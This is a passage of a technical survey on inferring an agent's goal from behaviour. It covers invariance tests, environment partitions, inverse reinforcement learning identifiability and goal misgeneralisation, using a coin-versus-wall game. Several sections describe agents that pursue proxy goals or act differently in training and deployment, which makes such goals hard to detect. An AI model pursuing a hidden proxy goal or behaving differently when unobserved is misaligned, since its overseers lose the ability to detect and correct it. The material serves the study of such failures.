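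The partition that EIIL looks for is not unique either. Sorting the moves by direction would make the wall side just as unstable but leave no invariant cue. Lin and colleagues similarly object that EIIL can use each record's label to assign it separately, so it can produce a partition in which even the truly invariant feature varies.

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) sorts recorded trajectories to minimise the prediction error of the models fitted to them, whereas EIIL looks for groups in which a model's predictions are unstable. The records do not determine which criterion to use, so someone has to choose.

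### The regress to a description of the task

A good partition varies the nuisance, meaning whatever is irrelevant to the goal, and leaves the goal's role unchanged. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, states the corresponding requirements exactly for ICP. The process that produces the outcome must stay the same across environments, as ICP always requires. In addition, if a set of predictors includes an effect of the outcome or omits a direct cause, its relation to the outcome must differ between at least two environments. When these conditions hold, the sets that pass ICP's invariance test are exactly those that contain every direct cause and no effects of the outcome.

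The conditions can fail separately. Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, point out that a measurement taken downstream in a biological system may have a stable relation to the outcome without helping to produce it. This happens when the environments have not disturbed the link between the outcome and its effect. To check that the environments have disturbed every such link, a researcher must already know which variables are effects, which is part of what the method was supposed to find out.

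A designer of levels for the coin game faces the same difficulty. To separate the coin from the wall, the designer has to believe that the wall is a nuisance and that the agent should get the coin wherever it lies, which is already a description of the task. Using an earlier invariance test to show that the wall is a nuisance would require another partition, which would also need to be justified. The images of digits don't determine which feature is the nuisance either, since it is colour for someone who wants to read the digits but shape for someone who wants to sort the images by ink.

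The regress is less damaging than it may seem, because the designer does not need a complete description of the task. People can often say that something doesn't matter without being able to list everything that does. A person training a household robot may be unable to define tidiness but still be sure that it does not depend on the colour of the walls. Varying that colour would be a sensible use of the test.

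This partial knowledge helps only with the nuisances the designer thinks of. Some proxies coincide with the goal in every recorded situation, so no way of dividing the records can distinguish them from it.

Knowing the task helps more with the training question than with the attribution question. A designer who wants an agent to get coins knows that the wall is a nuisance. An observer trying to identify an existing agent's goal needs to know what is a nuisance for that agent, and that may be the coin.

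### Goals that include the environment

An observer can also reach a different verdict with the same partition by changing what counts as part of the state. Researchers often describe an agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, a model that specifies the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards. In *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015), each context $c$ has its own process, with its own transition probabilities and reward function $R_c$. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) instead uses a single process in which each state is a pair $(c, s')$. The context $c$ stays the same throughout an episode, while the rest of the state, $s'$, can change.

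If $c$ is the environment's label, any set of separate goals can be combined into one:

$$R(c, s') = R_c(s')$$

Suppose an agent goes for the coin in environment 1 and the wall in environment 2. Its combined goal, "the coin in environment 1 and the wall in environment 2", is the same in both. More generally, let a combined reward function equal $R_1$ in the first environment and $R_2$ in the second. Because the environment does not change within an episode, an agent that acts optimally for $R_1$ in the first and for $R_2$ in the second also acts optimally for the combined function. Some reward function always fits the agent's behaviour in each environment, so a combined one always fits its behaviour in both, and every policy passes the invariance test.

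*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The agent should therefore choose action 1 in context 0 and action 0 in context 1. An observer who leaves the context out of the state will see the agent seek one action and then avoid it, as if its goal had reversed. An observer who includes the context will see a single goal, to choose the action that differs from the context. In the same way, an agent that pursues the intended goal in training and a different one in deployment would count as having one unchanging goal if the state included whether it was in training or deployment.

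Forbidding reward functions from depending on the environment's label would not make them independent of the environment, because an agent's observations may reveal which environment it is in. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) considers agents whose observations contain everything relevant to predicting what happens next. Any part of the context that affects transitions or rewards must then be encoded in the observations, as when an image of a grid shows the doorways and the location of the goal. A reward function that depended only on the image could still give different scores in different environments.

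The observer also cannot forbid every conditional goal, since many ordinary goals are conditional. A commuter who carries an umbrella only on wet days does not change goals when the weather changes, and "reach the marked square" refers to a different square in each grid. Preferring simpler reward functions would exclude many contrived combinations, but how simple a goal looks depends on the vocabulary available for describing it. "Get the coin" is short if the state description has a variable for the coin, and long if it lists only the colours of pixels. The observer therefore has to decide which conditions a goal may reasonably contain, which requires the same kind of judgement about the task as choosing a partition.

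### Ways of choosing a partition

One response to the regress is to use partitions that nobody invented for the purpose, such as different times, places or physical interventions, as Arjovsky and colleagues recommend. They note that the handwriting samples behind MNIST came from different writers working under different conditions, and that researchers destroyed this information when they shuffled the images. They write that shuffling is "something that we do, not something that Nature does for us".

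Under a rule from Peters and colleagues, the tester may split the records by any variable that the outcome does not influence, such as one whose value was settled before the outcome. Once the outcome's direct causes are known, such a variable provides no further information about the outcome, so the split preserves ICP's limit on false causes. The rule would allow sorting games by date or by level designer. It would forbid sorting them by whether the agent collected the coin, or by whether it moved towards the wall, as EIIL would do here.

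Suppose both partitions in the table came from facts settled before the agent moved, and ICP's other assumptions hold. The complete set of direct causes would then have to pass under both partitions. The coin side fails under the second, and the wall side fails under the first. The two together also fail, because when the coin and the wall are on the same side, the agent goes to that side 92% of the time in half A and 96% in half B. Under these assumptions, the agent must therefore be responding to something the observer did not record.

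A natural partition can't guarantee that the environments differ in the right way. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, measure this difference with a number $\gamma$, which reflects how far the average values of the spurious features vary between environments once the invariant features are held fixed. If $\gamma$ is zero, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the invariant features. In one setting they analyse, the amount of data needed is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples it. They conclude that a few diverse environments can be more informative than many similar ones. CoinRun's many layouts were similar in this sense because they all kept the coin beside the wall.

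The environments must also overlap. Patel points out that a comparison is meaningful only for situations that occur in both environments. If the coin is always on the left in one group and always on the right in the other, the observer cannot check whether the agent responds to a coin on the left in the same way in both. Dividing the records by time can also be a poor choice, because if the agent is still learning, its goal may change between the early records and the late ones.

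*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes a practical check on a proposed partition. It compares how much information the environment's label carries about the outcome with how much it carries about a prediction made from the inputs. A difference close to zero suggests that the label is related to the outcome only through the inputs. The difference was within 0.003 of zero on three of four benchmarks. But both partitions of the coin records would pass. In each half of either partition, the agent goes left 50% of the time, and so does a prediction based on the wall side, so the label carries no information about either. The check can expose some bad partitions, but it could not distinguish between the coin and the wall here.

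A second response is to look for the partition with the help of an *auxiliary variable*, meaning extra information recorded with each observation, such as its time or location. In Lin and colleagues' method, a function $\rho$ sorts records into environments using only the auxiliary variable $Z$. It looks for the partition that makes the current features most unstable, while the learner looks for features that predict well and stay stable. For this to identify the invariant features $X_v$, two conditions must hold:

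$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v) \quad \text{for every } \rho$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s^k) - H(Y \mid X_s^k, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0 \quad \text{for some } \rho, \text{ for each spurious feature } X_s^k$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known, and $C$ is a constant. Under the first condition, the auxiliary variable adds no information about the outcome once the invariant features are known. Under the second, for each spurious feature, some partition exposes it as spurious. Lin and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, each condition is necessary and the two together are sufficient.

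The method works well with a suitable auxiliary variable. In one simulation, a spurious feature was 99.9% reliable in the first half of a period and 70% reliable in the second. Using only the time of each record, the method scored 85.4% in the worst of four test environments, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true partition and 16.8% for EIIL.

Less suitable variables gave weaker results. Lin and colleagues also trained models to recognise types of land cover from satellite data that excluded Africa, then tested them on Africa. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as the auxiliary variable and 62.5% with climate. They attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

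But the first condition refers to the invariant features, which the observer is trying to find. Suppose $Z$ records which half of the first partition a move belongs to. $Z$ adds no information about the direction if the coin side is known, but if only the wall side is known, it reduces the remaining uncertainty about the direction from 0.610 to 0.595 bits. Both conditions hold if the coin is the invariant feature. If $Z$ instead records the half of the second partition, both hold if the wall is the invariant feature. Chen and colleagues object that nobody can verify the conditions without further assumptions, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that choosing $Z$ takes some prior knowledge of how it is connected to the outcome. The observer therefore needs to know something about what the agent responds to, though less than the full task.

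The remaining option is to accept that the verdict is relative to a set of environments. Peters and colleagues define the causes that ICP can identify relative to such a set, and including more environments can add to these causes but never remove any. An observer could likewise say that an agent pursues the coin "across these levels" and list the levels. Two observers with different lists could then reach different verdicts without contradicting each other.

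This is a reasonable way to treat an agent that will work only in known conditions. A company that runs a sorting machine in one warehouse may care only about the parcels, lighting and layouts found there. But this approach makes the test less appealing, because the result again depends on someone's description of the task. It is also little help with unforeseen situations, because nobody can put them on the list.

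## Recovering a reward from behaviour when the agent's beliefs are known

The invariance test works best when the observer and the agent both know how each environment behaves and the observer can choose the environments. The observer then has no old records to sort and less need to guess which features are a nuisance. Researchers have proved that, under these conditions, observing an agent in a small number of environments can be enough to identify its reward function. They have also found a way to check in advance whether two particular environments will be enough.

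The reward function is worth recovering because behaviour changes with circumstances. Cao and colleagues quote the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people adjust their decision rules when a government changes its policy, so a model of their old decisions will mispredict the new ones. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial trades. An economist can't predict how investors will respond to the tax from records of their earlier trades alone, and needs to know their preferences.

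### Why one environment leaves many candidates

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, derived the inequalities that a reward function must satisfy for an agent's policy to be optimal. They found that many reward functions can satisfy these inequalities in a single environment.

Each state gives one inequality for every action the agent could have taken instead. A grid of 100 cells with five actions therefore gives 400 inequalities for 100 unknown scores. These inequalities limit the scores but don't determine their exact values. For example, if room B must score at least as highly as room A, B could score 1 point more or 100 points more.

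Amin and Singh give an example in a grid world, where an agent takes a shortest path to a cell $x$ from wherever it starts. Every move is consistent with only $x$ being rewarding, but also with another cell, $y$, carrying a smaller reward and the agent passing through $y$ whenever a shortest path to $x$ allows it. When the experimenter rearranges the walls, the agent's new route shows that $y$ is rewarding. In a further arrangement, the agent prefers $y$ if it is at most 4 steps away and $x$ is at least 11 steps away. If the discount factor were 0.8, the reward at $y$ would have to be at least $0.8^7$, or about a fifth, of the reward at $x$.

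Some environments reveal more about an agent's reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes a pair of environments in which a reward function learned in the first also works in the second, but one learned in the second may fail in the first.

Many methods deal with the ambiguity by adding a rule for choosing one candidate. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy beat its alternatives by the widest margin. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a preference for rewards with a simple structure, such as those that are zero almost everywhere. These rules can be useful, but they give no evidence that the agent has the goal they select.

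### Choosing environments that rule candidates out

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why an observer may fail to identify a reward function. *Representational unidentifiability* arises because rescaling all the rewards or shifting them together does not change behaviour. An observer can resolve it by always setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when the experiments so far have not separated candidate reward functions that would lead to different behaviour somewhere, and more experiments can remove it.

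With 100 states, each reward function is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and the inequalities from one experiment define a region with flat sides. After several experiments, the only reward functions still possible are those that lie in every region.

A constant reward function always remains among the candidates, so Amin and Singh require a method to identify the reward function only when it is not constant. No method could meet a stricter requirement, because an indifferent agent could behave exactly like one that wants coins. A method that always classified indifferent agents correctly would therefore sometimes classify an agent that wants coins as indifferent.

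Amin and Singh show that a simple procedure finds the rest of the reward function if the experimenter can choose any dynamics. Suppose there are 100 states. The experimenter groups them in pairs and lets the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other state in the pair. The state it chooses has a reward at least as high as the other's. One environment can hold all 50 pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. Seven experiments find the best state, and seven more find the worst.

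The experimenter then gives the worst state a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. From every other state, the agent can either stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to the best state or the worst. If it stays when the chance of the best state is 50% but gambles when the chance is 75%, its current state must score between 0.5 and 0.75. Each further experiment halves this interval for every state at once, and seven experiments narrow it to less than 0.01.

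That makes 21 experiments for 100 states and 47 for a million. The number grows in proportion to $\log(d/\epsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states and $\epsilon$ is the error the experimenter will accept.

Few experimenters have this much control. Someone studying a mouse in a maze, for example, can move the walls but cannot make a step taken in one corner end in another. For such cases, Amin and Singh propose a greedy method. For each available environment, it computes the least that the agent's behaviour there could shrink the volume of remaining candidate rewards. It then chooses the environment where this guaranteed reduction is largest.

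The greedy method works well because experiments have diminishing returns. An environment never removes more candidates later than it would have removed earlier. If the best possible strategy can guarantee a certain reduction in volume with $n$ experiments, the greedy method comes within $\epsilon$ of that reduction after at most $n \ln(V/\epsilon)$ experiments, where $V$ is an upper bound on the initial volume. For example, if $n$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 1% of $V$, the bound is about 46 experiments.

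Amin and Singh simulated agents in mazes of 100 cells, where one cell was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They first tried to recover these rewards from one maze at a time, and repeated this with many mazes and settings. Even the best combination was off by more than 5 points in at least one cell. They found that choosing a series of mazes for their effect on the volume identified the rewards effectively.

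An experimenter can also vary what the agent gains from a task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who has lasting preferences, such as driving courteously, and faces tasks that each add a known reward, such as points for parking. By changing the known reward until the person's choice changes, the experimenter can measure the lasting preference in the same units as that reward. This removes the ambiguity in the reward function's scale, and the number of demonstrations needed grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

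This guarantee fails if the experimenter cannot choose the tasks, because the same uninformative task might come up every day. Amin and colleagues show that a learner can still limit its mistakes. Each time its policy falls short by more than $\epsilon$, the person demonstrates the right policy, and the number of mistakes is at most proportional to $d^2\log(d/\epsilon)$. A learner may therefore learn to act well on someone's behalf without identifying their reward function.

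### When two environments are enough

An agent that always takes a best action reveals only that this action is at least as good as the others. Cao and colleagues study *entropy-regularised* agents, which receive a bonus for varying their choices on top of their reward. Such an agent takes better actions more often but sometimes takes every action. The frequencies show how much better one action is than another, so they give the observer equations rather than inequalities. Unequal frequencies also rule out a constant reward function, because the agent would then choose every action equally often.

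The probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\left(\frac{r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s') - v(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for the action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for variety. The *value* $v(s)$ is the total discounted reward, including bonuses, that the agent can expect from state $s$ onwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

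$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The observer knows everything on the right except the values. Cao and colleagues prove that any choice of values gives a reward function that fits the policy. Counting the unknowns makes this plausible. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy gives only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free.

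Changing the values in this formula adds reward when the agent reaches a state and subtracts reward when it leaves, which researchers call *potential shaping*. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), this ambiguity remains "regardless of how rich the data is". *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when the dynamics and starting conditions are fixed, the only other changes to the reward that preserve behaviour are those in situations the agent never visits.

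A second environment can remove the freedom, because the same rewards must fit both policies. For each action $a$, let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities in the first environment and $Q_a$ the one in the second. The discount factors are $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Two abbreviations keep the algebra short:

$$F_a = I - \gamma_1 P_a, \qquad G_a = I - \gamma_2 Q_a$$

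Let $u$ and $w$ list the values of all the states in the first and second environments, and let $\pi_a^1$ and $\pi_a^2$ list the probabilities of taking action $a$ in each state. Writing the formula for $r$ once for each environment and setting the results equal gives

$$F_a u - G_a w = \lambda\left(\log \pi_a^2 - \log \pi_a^1\right)$$

The right-hand side contains only observed probabilities. Stacking these equations for all $k$ actions gives a single system whose matrix is

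$$M = \begin{pmatrix} F_{a_1} & -G_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ F_{a_k} & -G_{a_k} \end{pmatrix}$$

$M$ has $2|S|$ columns, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Its *rank*, the number of independent equations it contains, is always less than $2|S|$ because adding a constant $c$ to every reward changes the values without changing either policy. Every value rises by $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ in the first environment and by $c/(1-\gamma_2)$ in the second.

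If this is the only change that goes unnoticed, the rank is $2|S| - 1$. The equations then fix the values up to a constant, and the formula for $r$ gives the rewards up to a constant. If the rank is lower, some other change to the values also satisfies the equations, and it alters the rewards in a more complicated way without altering either policy. The observer can therefore recover the reward function up to a constant exactly when

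$$\operatorname{rank}(M) = 2|S| - 1$$

Cao and colleagues stated an equivalent condition that is harder to check, and Rolland and colleagues turned it into this one.

The matrix contains transition probabilities and discount factors but no rewards. An observer can therefore check whether two environments differ enough before seeing the agent act and without any idea of its goal. This partly answers the worry that nobody can choose suitable environments without first describing the task. But the observer still has to decide what counts as a state, and that decision can involve a judgement about the task.

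### An example with two states

Suppose an agent can be in state A or state B and can choose to stay or switch. The discount factor is 0.5. Staying always works. Switching always works in the first environment, but in the second it works only half the time, and otherwise the agent remains where it is. The matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & -0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 & -0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 & -0.75 & 0.25 \\ -0.5 & 1 & 0.25 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

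The rows, from top to bottom, are for staying in A, staying in B, switching in A and switching in B. The columns are for the values of A and B in the first environment, then their values in the second.

The rank is four minus the number of independent changes to the four values that make every row zero. The rows for staying are zero only if each state's value changes by the same amount in both environments. The rows for switching are then zero only if the values of A and B also change by the same amount. All four values must therefore change by the same amount, which leaves one independent change. The rank is $4 - 1 = 3$, as the condition requires, so the observer can recover the rewards.

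If switching always worked in both environments, the rows for switching would also give zero whenever each state's value changed by the same amount in both environments. The values of A and B could then change independently, so the rank would be $4 - 2 = 2$ and the observer could not recover the rewards.

Two candidate reward functions show what the second environment adds. One gives the agent a point for every step it begins in B. The other gives it a point for choosing "switch" in A and takes one away for choosing "switch" in B. The table shows how often an agent with each reward function would choose "switch" in A, with $\lambda = 1$.

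| Reward function | Switching always works | Switching works half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point for each step begun in B | 62% | 58% |
| 1 point for choosing "switch" in A, −1 for choosing it in B | 62% | 66% |

The agents behave identically in both A and B in the first environment. When switching becomes unreliable, the agent that wants to be in B tries to switch less often because it is less likely to get there. The agent that likes choosing "switch" in A tries more often because a failed attempt leaves it in A, where it can earn the reward again.

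For the agent that wants to be in B, the choice probabilities in the two environments imply that B is worth exactly 1 more than A in the first environment. Substituting this difference into the formula for $r$ gives each action in B a reward 1 higher than each action in A, which is the correct reward function.

The rank condition assumes exact transition probabilities, but observers usually have to estimate them. Rolland and colleagues derive a margin of error within which the condition is certain to hold for the true probabilities. In the two-state example, knowing the success rate of switching to within about six percentage points is enough. If switching worked 90% of the time in the second environment, the rank would still be 3, but the observer would need to know the success rate to within about one percentage point. Environments that barely differ can therefore identify a reward function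 in theory but require more precise estimates than anyone can obtain.

Rolland and colleagues also checked the condition in simulations. In 100 trials with random dynamics, 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, which is $2 \times 18 - 1$. In a 100-cell grid where moves sometimes went astray, two different error rates were enough to recover the rewards, including separate penalties for moving right, down and left.

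Agents with different discount factors can provide the same information in a single environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that this works when the actions have sufficiently different effects, as they do in the first environment of the example. If rewards depend only on the state, the same requirement determines when Cao and colleagues' method can identify a reward function from one environment. Assuming state-only rewards would rule out the agent that likes choosing "switch", but only because the observer had decided beforehand that the agent could not have such a preference.

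Demonstrations can be hard to obtain even when the environment is easy to change. A robotics laboratory can alter the weight of an object itself, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes observing the expert in every available environment in turn until the reward estimate is reliable enough to guide the next choice. The method then picks the environment whose best policy depends most on parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it learned equally transferable rewards from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations other methods needed.

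### Variables that the agent cannot influence

An *exogenous variable* is one that the agent's actions don't affect, such as the weather for a farmer or, roughly, the stock market for a small investor. Rolland and colleagues prove that if the state includes an exogenous variable whose next value depends only on its present value, no number of observed experts or environments is enough to identify an unrestricted reward function, even up to a constant.

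Suppose a farmer enjoys rain and gains 5 points on every rainy day, on top of whatever rain does for the crops. The farmer can't change how often it rains, so every policy gains the same amount from these points, and the farmer behaves exactly like one who doesn't enjoy rain. Observing farmers in wetter and drier places doesn't help, because the bonus doesn't affect their choices there either. In the matrix, each additional kind of weather adds another change to the values that behaviour doesn't reveal.

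This gap doesn't affect predictions as long as the weather stays outside the farmer's control. Rolland and colleagues show that observations in two environments are enough to predict optimal behaviour in a third exactly when observing an expert in the third would not narrow the remaining candidate rewards any further.

One test used a grid where wind from one of four directions pushed the agent an extra step. Each expert had a different pattern of winds. Watching more experts narrowed the set of candidate reward functions, but only up to four experts. The reward function recovered from four experts was wrong, but a policy trained on it was optimal under a new pattern of winds.

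A model of a firm's investment gave a similar result. The firm chooses how much to invest, while its productivity changes for reasons beyond its control. With 400 states, identifying the reward function required a rank of 799, and two environments gave only 552. Those two environments were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third environment where productivity was far more volatile.

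The gap matters if the agent might gain influence over the variable. If someone invented a machine for making rain, the farmer who enjoys rain would use it more than the farmer who doesn't, and no earlier observation could have distinguished them. The same problem would arise if an engineer used the recovered reward function to train a system that could affect something the original agent could not. The gap also matters to anyone who wants to know what the agent cares about for its own sake, even if the answer doesn't affect its behaviour.

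Restricting the possible rewards can remove the remaining ambiguity. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the firm's reward was a weighted sum of its sales, its existing capital and its new investment. Behaviour in the two environments then determined all three weights exactly. This result depended partly on the assumption, which allowed productivity to affect the reward only through sales.

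### What the results assume

These results depend on several assumptions about the agent and the observer. The table gives an example of how each might fail.

| Assumption | Example of a breach | How it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts optimally, or varies its choices in the assumed way | A person prefers a small prize now to a larger one tomorrow, but reverses the choice when both are a year away | No reward function with a fixed discount factor fits both choices |
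| The agent and the observer both know the dynamics | The agent believes that switching always works | Its behaviour stays the same when switching becomes unreliable |
| The agent has one reward function in all the environments | The agent wants to be in B in one environment but not in another | No single reward function fits, or one that fits fails in a new environment |
| The states are the same everywhere and include everything the agent responds to | The agent behaves differently at night, but the observer does not record the time | The agent's choices in the same recorded state follow different patterns by day and by night |

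People often violate the assumption about how agents choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that people often don't discount at the fixed rate that most methods assume, and are often sensitive to risk when the methods treat them as neutral. They argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, so it matters how much error a method can tolerate. Villin and colleagues prove that their guarantees still hold when the expert is imperfect, with an added error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

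Behaviour in a single environment cannot show that any of these assumptions is false for an entropy-regularised agent, because some reward function fits its policy perfectly as long as every action has a nonzero probability. With two environments, the equations may have no solution, in which case at least one assumption is wrong. For an optimal agent, the equivalent warning sign is that only constant reward functions fit the behaviour.

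In the two-state example, the check adds the logarithm of the odds of switching rather than staying in state A to the same quantity for state B. The total must be the same in both environments, because the advantage of moving from A to B cancels the disadvantage of moving back, leaving only the agent's preference for the actions themselves. An agent that became more inclined to switch in both states would fail the check.

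Other breaches would pass this test. Suppose an agent wants to be in B in the first environment, so it switches 62% of the time in A and 38% of the time in B. In the second environment it has lost interest and chooses at random. The total is zero in both environments, and the equations have a solution, which gives the agent 0 points for staying in A, −1 for switching in A, 2 for staying in B and 3 for switching in B. This reward function fits both policies perfectly, although the agent's goal has changed.

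An agent that mistakenly believed switching always worked would also pass, and the solution would wrongly include a preference for certain actions. The observer can guard against such mistakes by holding out one environment to test the recovered reward function. If switching works only one time in ten in the held-out environment, the reward function recovered from the agent that lost interest predicts that it will choose "switch" in A 33% of the time, whereas an agent still choosing at random would do so 50% of the time.

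## Checking whether another goal passes the same test

Testing a reward function in a held-out environment exposes it as wrong only if the right one predicts different behaviour there. In the coin game, "get the coin" and "reach the wall" would both predict the agent's behaviour in every one of a thousand held-out original levels. Anyone who attributes a goal to the agent has to check which other goals would have passed the same test.

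### Why goals that coincide get the same result

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the set of training environments, and let $\Pi^*_R(e)$ be the set of policies that are optimal for the reward function $R$ in environment $e$. Suppose that two reward functions, $R$ and $R'$, have the same optimal policies in every training environment:

$$\Pi^*_R(e) = \Pi^*_{R'}(e) \quad \text{for every } e \in \mathcal{E}$$

The reward test accepts $R$ if the agent's policy belongs to $\Pi^*_R(e)$ in every environment $e$. Since the two sets are equal, the test either accepts both reward functions or rejects both.

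The same holds for any other test that uses only optimal behaviour in these environments. An agent pursuing $R$ and an agent pursuing $R'$ can leave identical records, and the test would then give the same result for both. Recording for longer or dividing the records differently doesn't help.

The proof covers only agents that act optimally. An entropy-regularised agent sometimes takes worse actions, and two goals with the same best actions might lead it to do so at different rates. But that wouldn't separate the coin from the wall if each goal is worth one point, because the two reward functions then give the same score in every state that occurs in the training levels. Agents pursuing either goal would make the same mistakes equally often.

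This is consistent with the positive results for reward recovery, which depend on environments that differ in the right ways. Arghal and colleagues say that behavioural experiments can identify a goal under strong assumptions, including the ability to design environments.

An observer can sometimes rule out a proxy using levels in which training could never have penalised it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. In such a level, a policy can still be optimal for the goal without being optimal for the proxy. Suppose a designer wants a robot to bring parcels to a room with two equally distant doors, and the proxy is to bring them through the left-hand door. A robot that pursues the proxy always does what the designer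 wants, so the feedback never discourages it. But if a robot uses the right-hand door, an observer can infer that it is not pursuing the proxy.

### What each version of the test does with the coin and the wall

In the test for the controlled variable, the tester might push the agent back towards the start of the level. This moves it away from the coin and the wall by the same distance. The agent then covers that distance again, so both guesses about its goal, the coin and the wall, pass the test.

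ICP returns neither the coin nor the wall, because each passes alone and the two sets share no members. *Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) gives an abstract example in which predictors 1 and 2 pass together and predictor 3 passes alone. The output is again empty, although the empty set fails the test. An empty output therefore doesn't mean that none of the predictors matter. Peters and colleagues regard returning an empty output in such cases as an advantage, because the method detects that the data cannot identify a cause and avoids a false discovery.

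The observer can still learn something from the sets that pass. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017) looked for the causes of national fertility rates among nine possible predictors, using continents as environments. Of the three sets that passed, one contained only the mortality rate of children under five, and the other two contained infant mortality along with various economic and social measures. The intersection of the three sets was empty, but the two mortality rates are so closely correlated that either can often replace the other.

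Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report *defining sets*, the smallest groups of predictors that share at least one member with every set that passes. The two mortality rates form one. If the method's assumptions hold, there is at least a 90% chance that one or both rates directly affect fertility, though the data do not show which. They found no consistent effect when they varied either rate alone in figures for Nigeria in 1993, but when they varied both together, every model that had passed predicted higher fertility with higher mortality.

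In the coin game, the coin and the wall would form a defining set. An observer could say that the agent is pursuing the coin, the wall or both, and could predict what it will do in any level that keeps them together. That may be enough if the agent only plays such levels.

IRM has no comparable way to abstain. In the introductory example from Arjovsky and colleagues, which uses photographs of cows and camels, IRM can discard the background if the relation between background and animal varies between environments. But if every cow stood on pasture and every camel in the desert in both environments, the background would satisfy IRM's constraint just as well as the animal's shape.

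A little algebra shows how much freedom this leaves. Let $C$ be 1 if the agent is at the coin and 0 otherwise, and let $W$ be the same for the wall. In the training levels $C = W$, so for any number $a$,

$$aC + (1-a)W = C = W$$

Every value of $a$ therefore gives the same predictions and error in every training environment. IRM's objective ranks them equally, so a learner may end up with any of them.

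The formula also describes a family of reward functions. The table shows the scores that three members of the family give to different states.

| State | Occurs in training | Coin only ($a = 1$) | Wall only ($a = 0$) | Half each ($a = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At neither | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At both | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At the coin only | No | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| At the wall only | No | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

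Reward recovery can succeed completely on the first two rows and provide no information about the last two. The rank condition guarantees a unique reward function, up to a constant, only for the states that the observer included in the matrix. If those are the states of the training levels, the observer recovers one function, and both "coin" and "wall" extend it to new states.

A test that separates two candidate goals may not separate others. Moving the coin showed that the agent was not pursuing it, but "reach the wall" and "move right" would still have produced the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues then built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. It kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which favours "move right". But the *critic*, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave the highest values to states where the agent was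 touching the wall but had not yet passed through it. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies, which could not be seen in the original levels.

### What ambiguous training can produce

Friedl and colleagues' result that ambiguous training may produce an agent with the wrong goal relies on the same coincidence. Let $U$ be the training objective, and suppose there is goal-environment ambiguity between $U$ and another goal $\tilde U$. Suppose also that $\tilde U$ *substantially diverges* from $U$, meaning that under some possible condition, every policy optimal for $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. That condition cannot occur in training, because there any policy optimal for one goal is also optimal for the other.

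Their proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly under all conditions. During training, its policies are optimal for $\tilde U$ and therefore also for $U$. If the training strategy may produce any agent that performs optimally in training, it may produce this one. Under the condition where the goals diverge, the agent does very badly by $U$ but is still fully competent, which is goal misgeneralisation.

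Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy *indifferent* between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may output either. They prove that the possible outputs of such a strategy always include an agent with the wrong goal, but the proof doesn't give its probability, which could be 1% or 99%. The result doesn't apply to developers who know that their method favours the intended goal, because that method is not indifferent. Developers can avoid the result by removing the ambiguity or by learning enough about which goals their training method favours.

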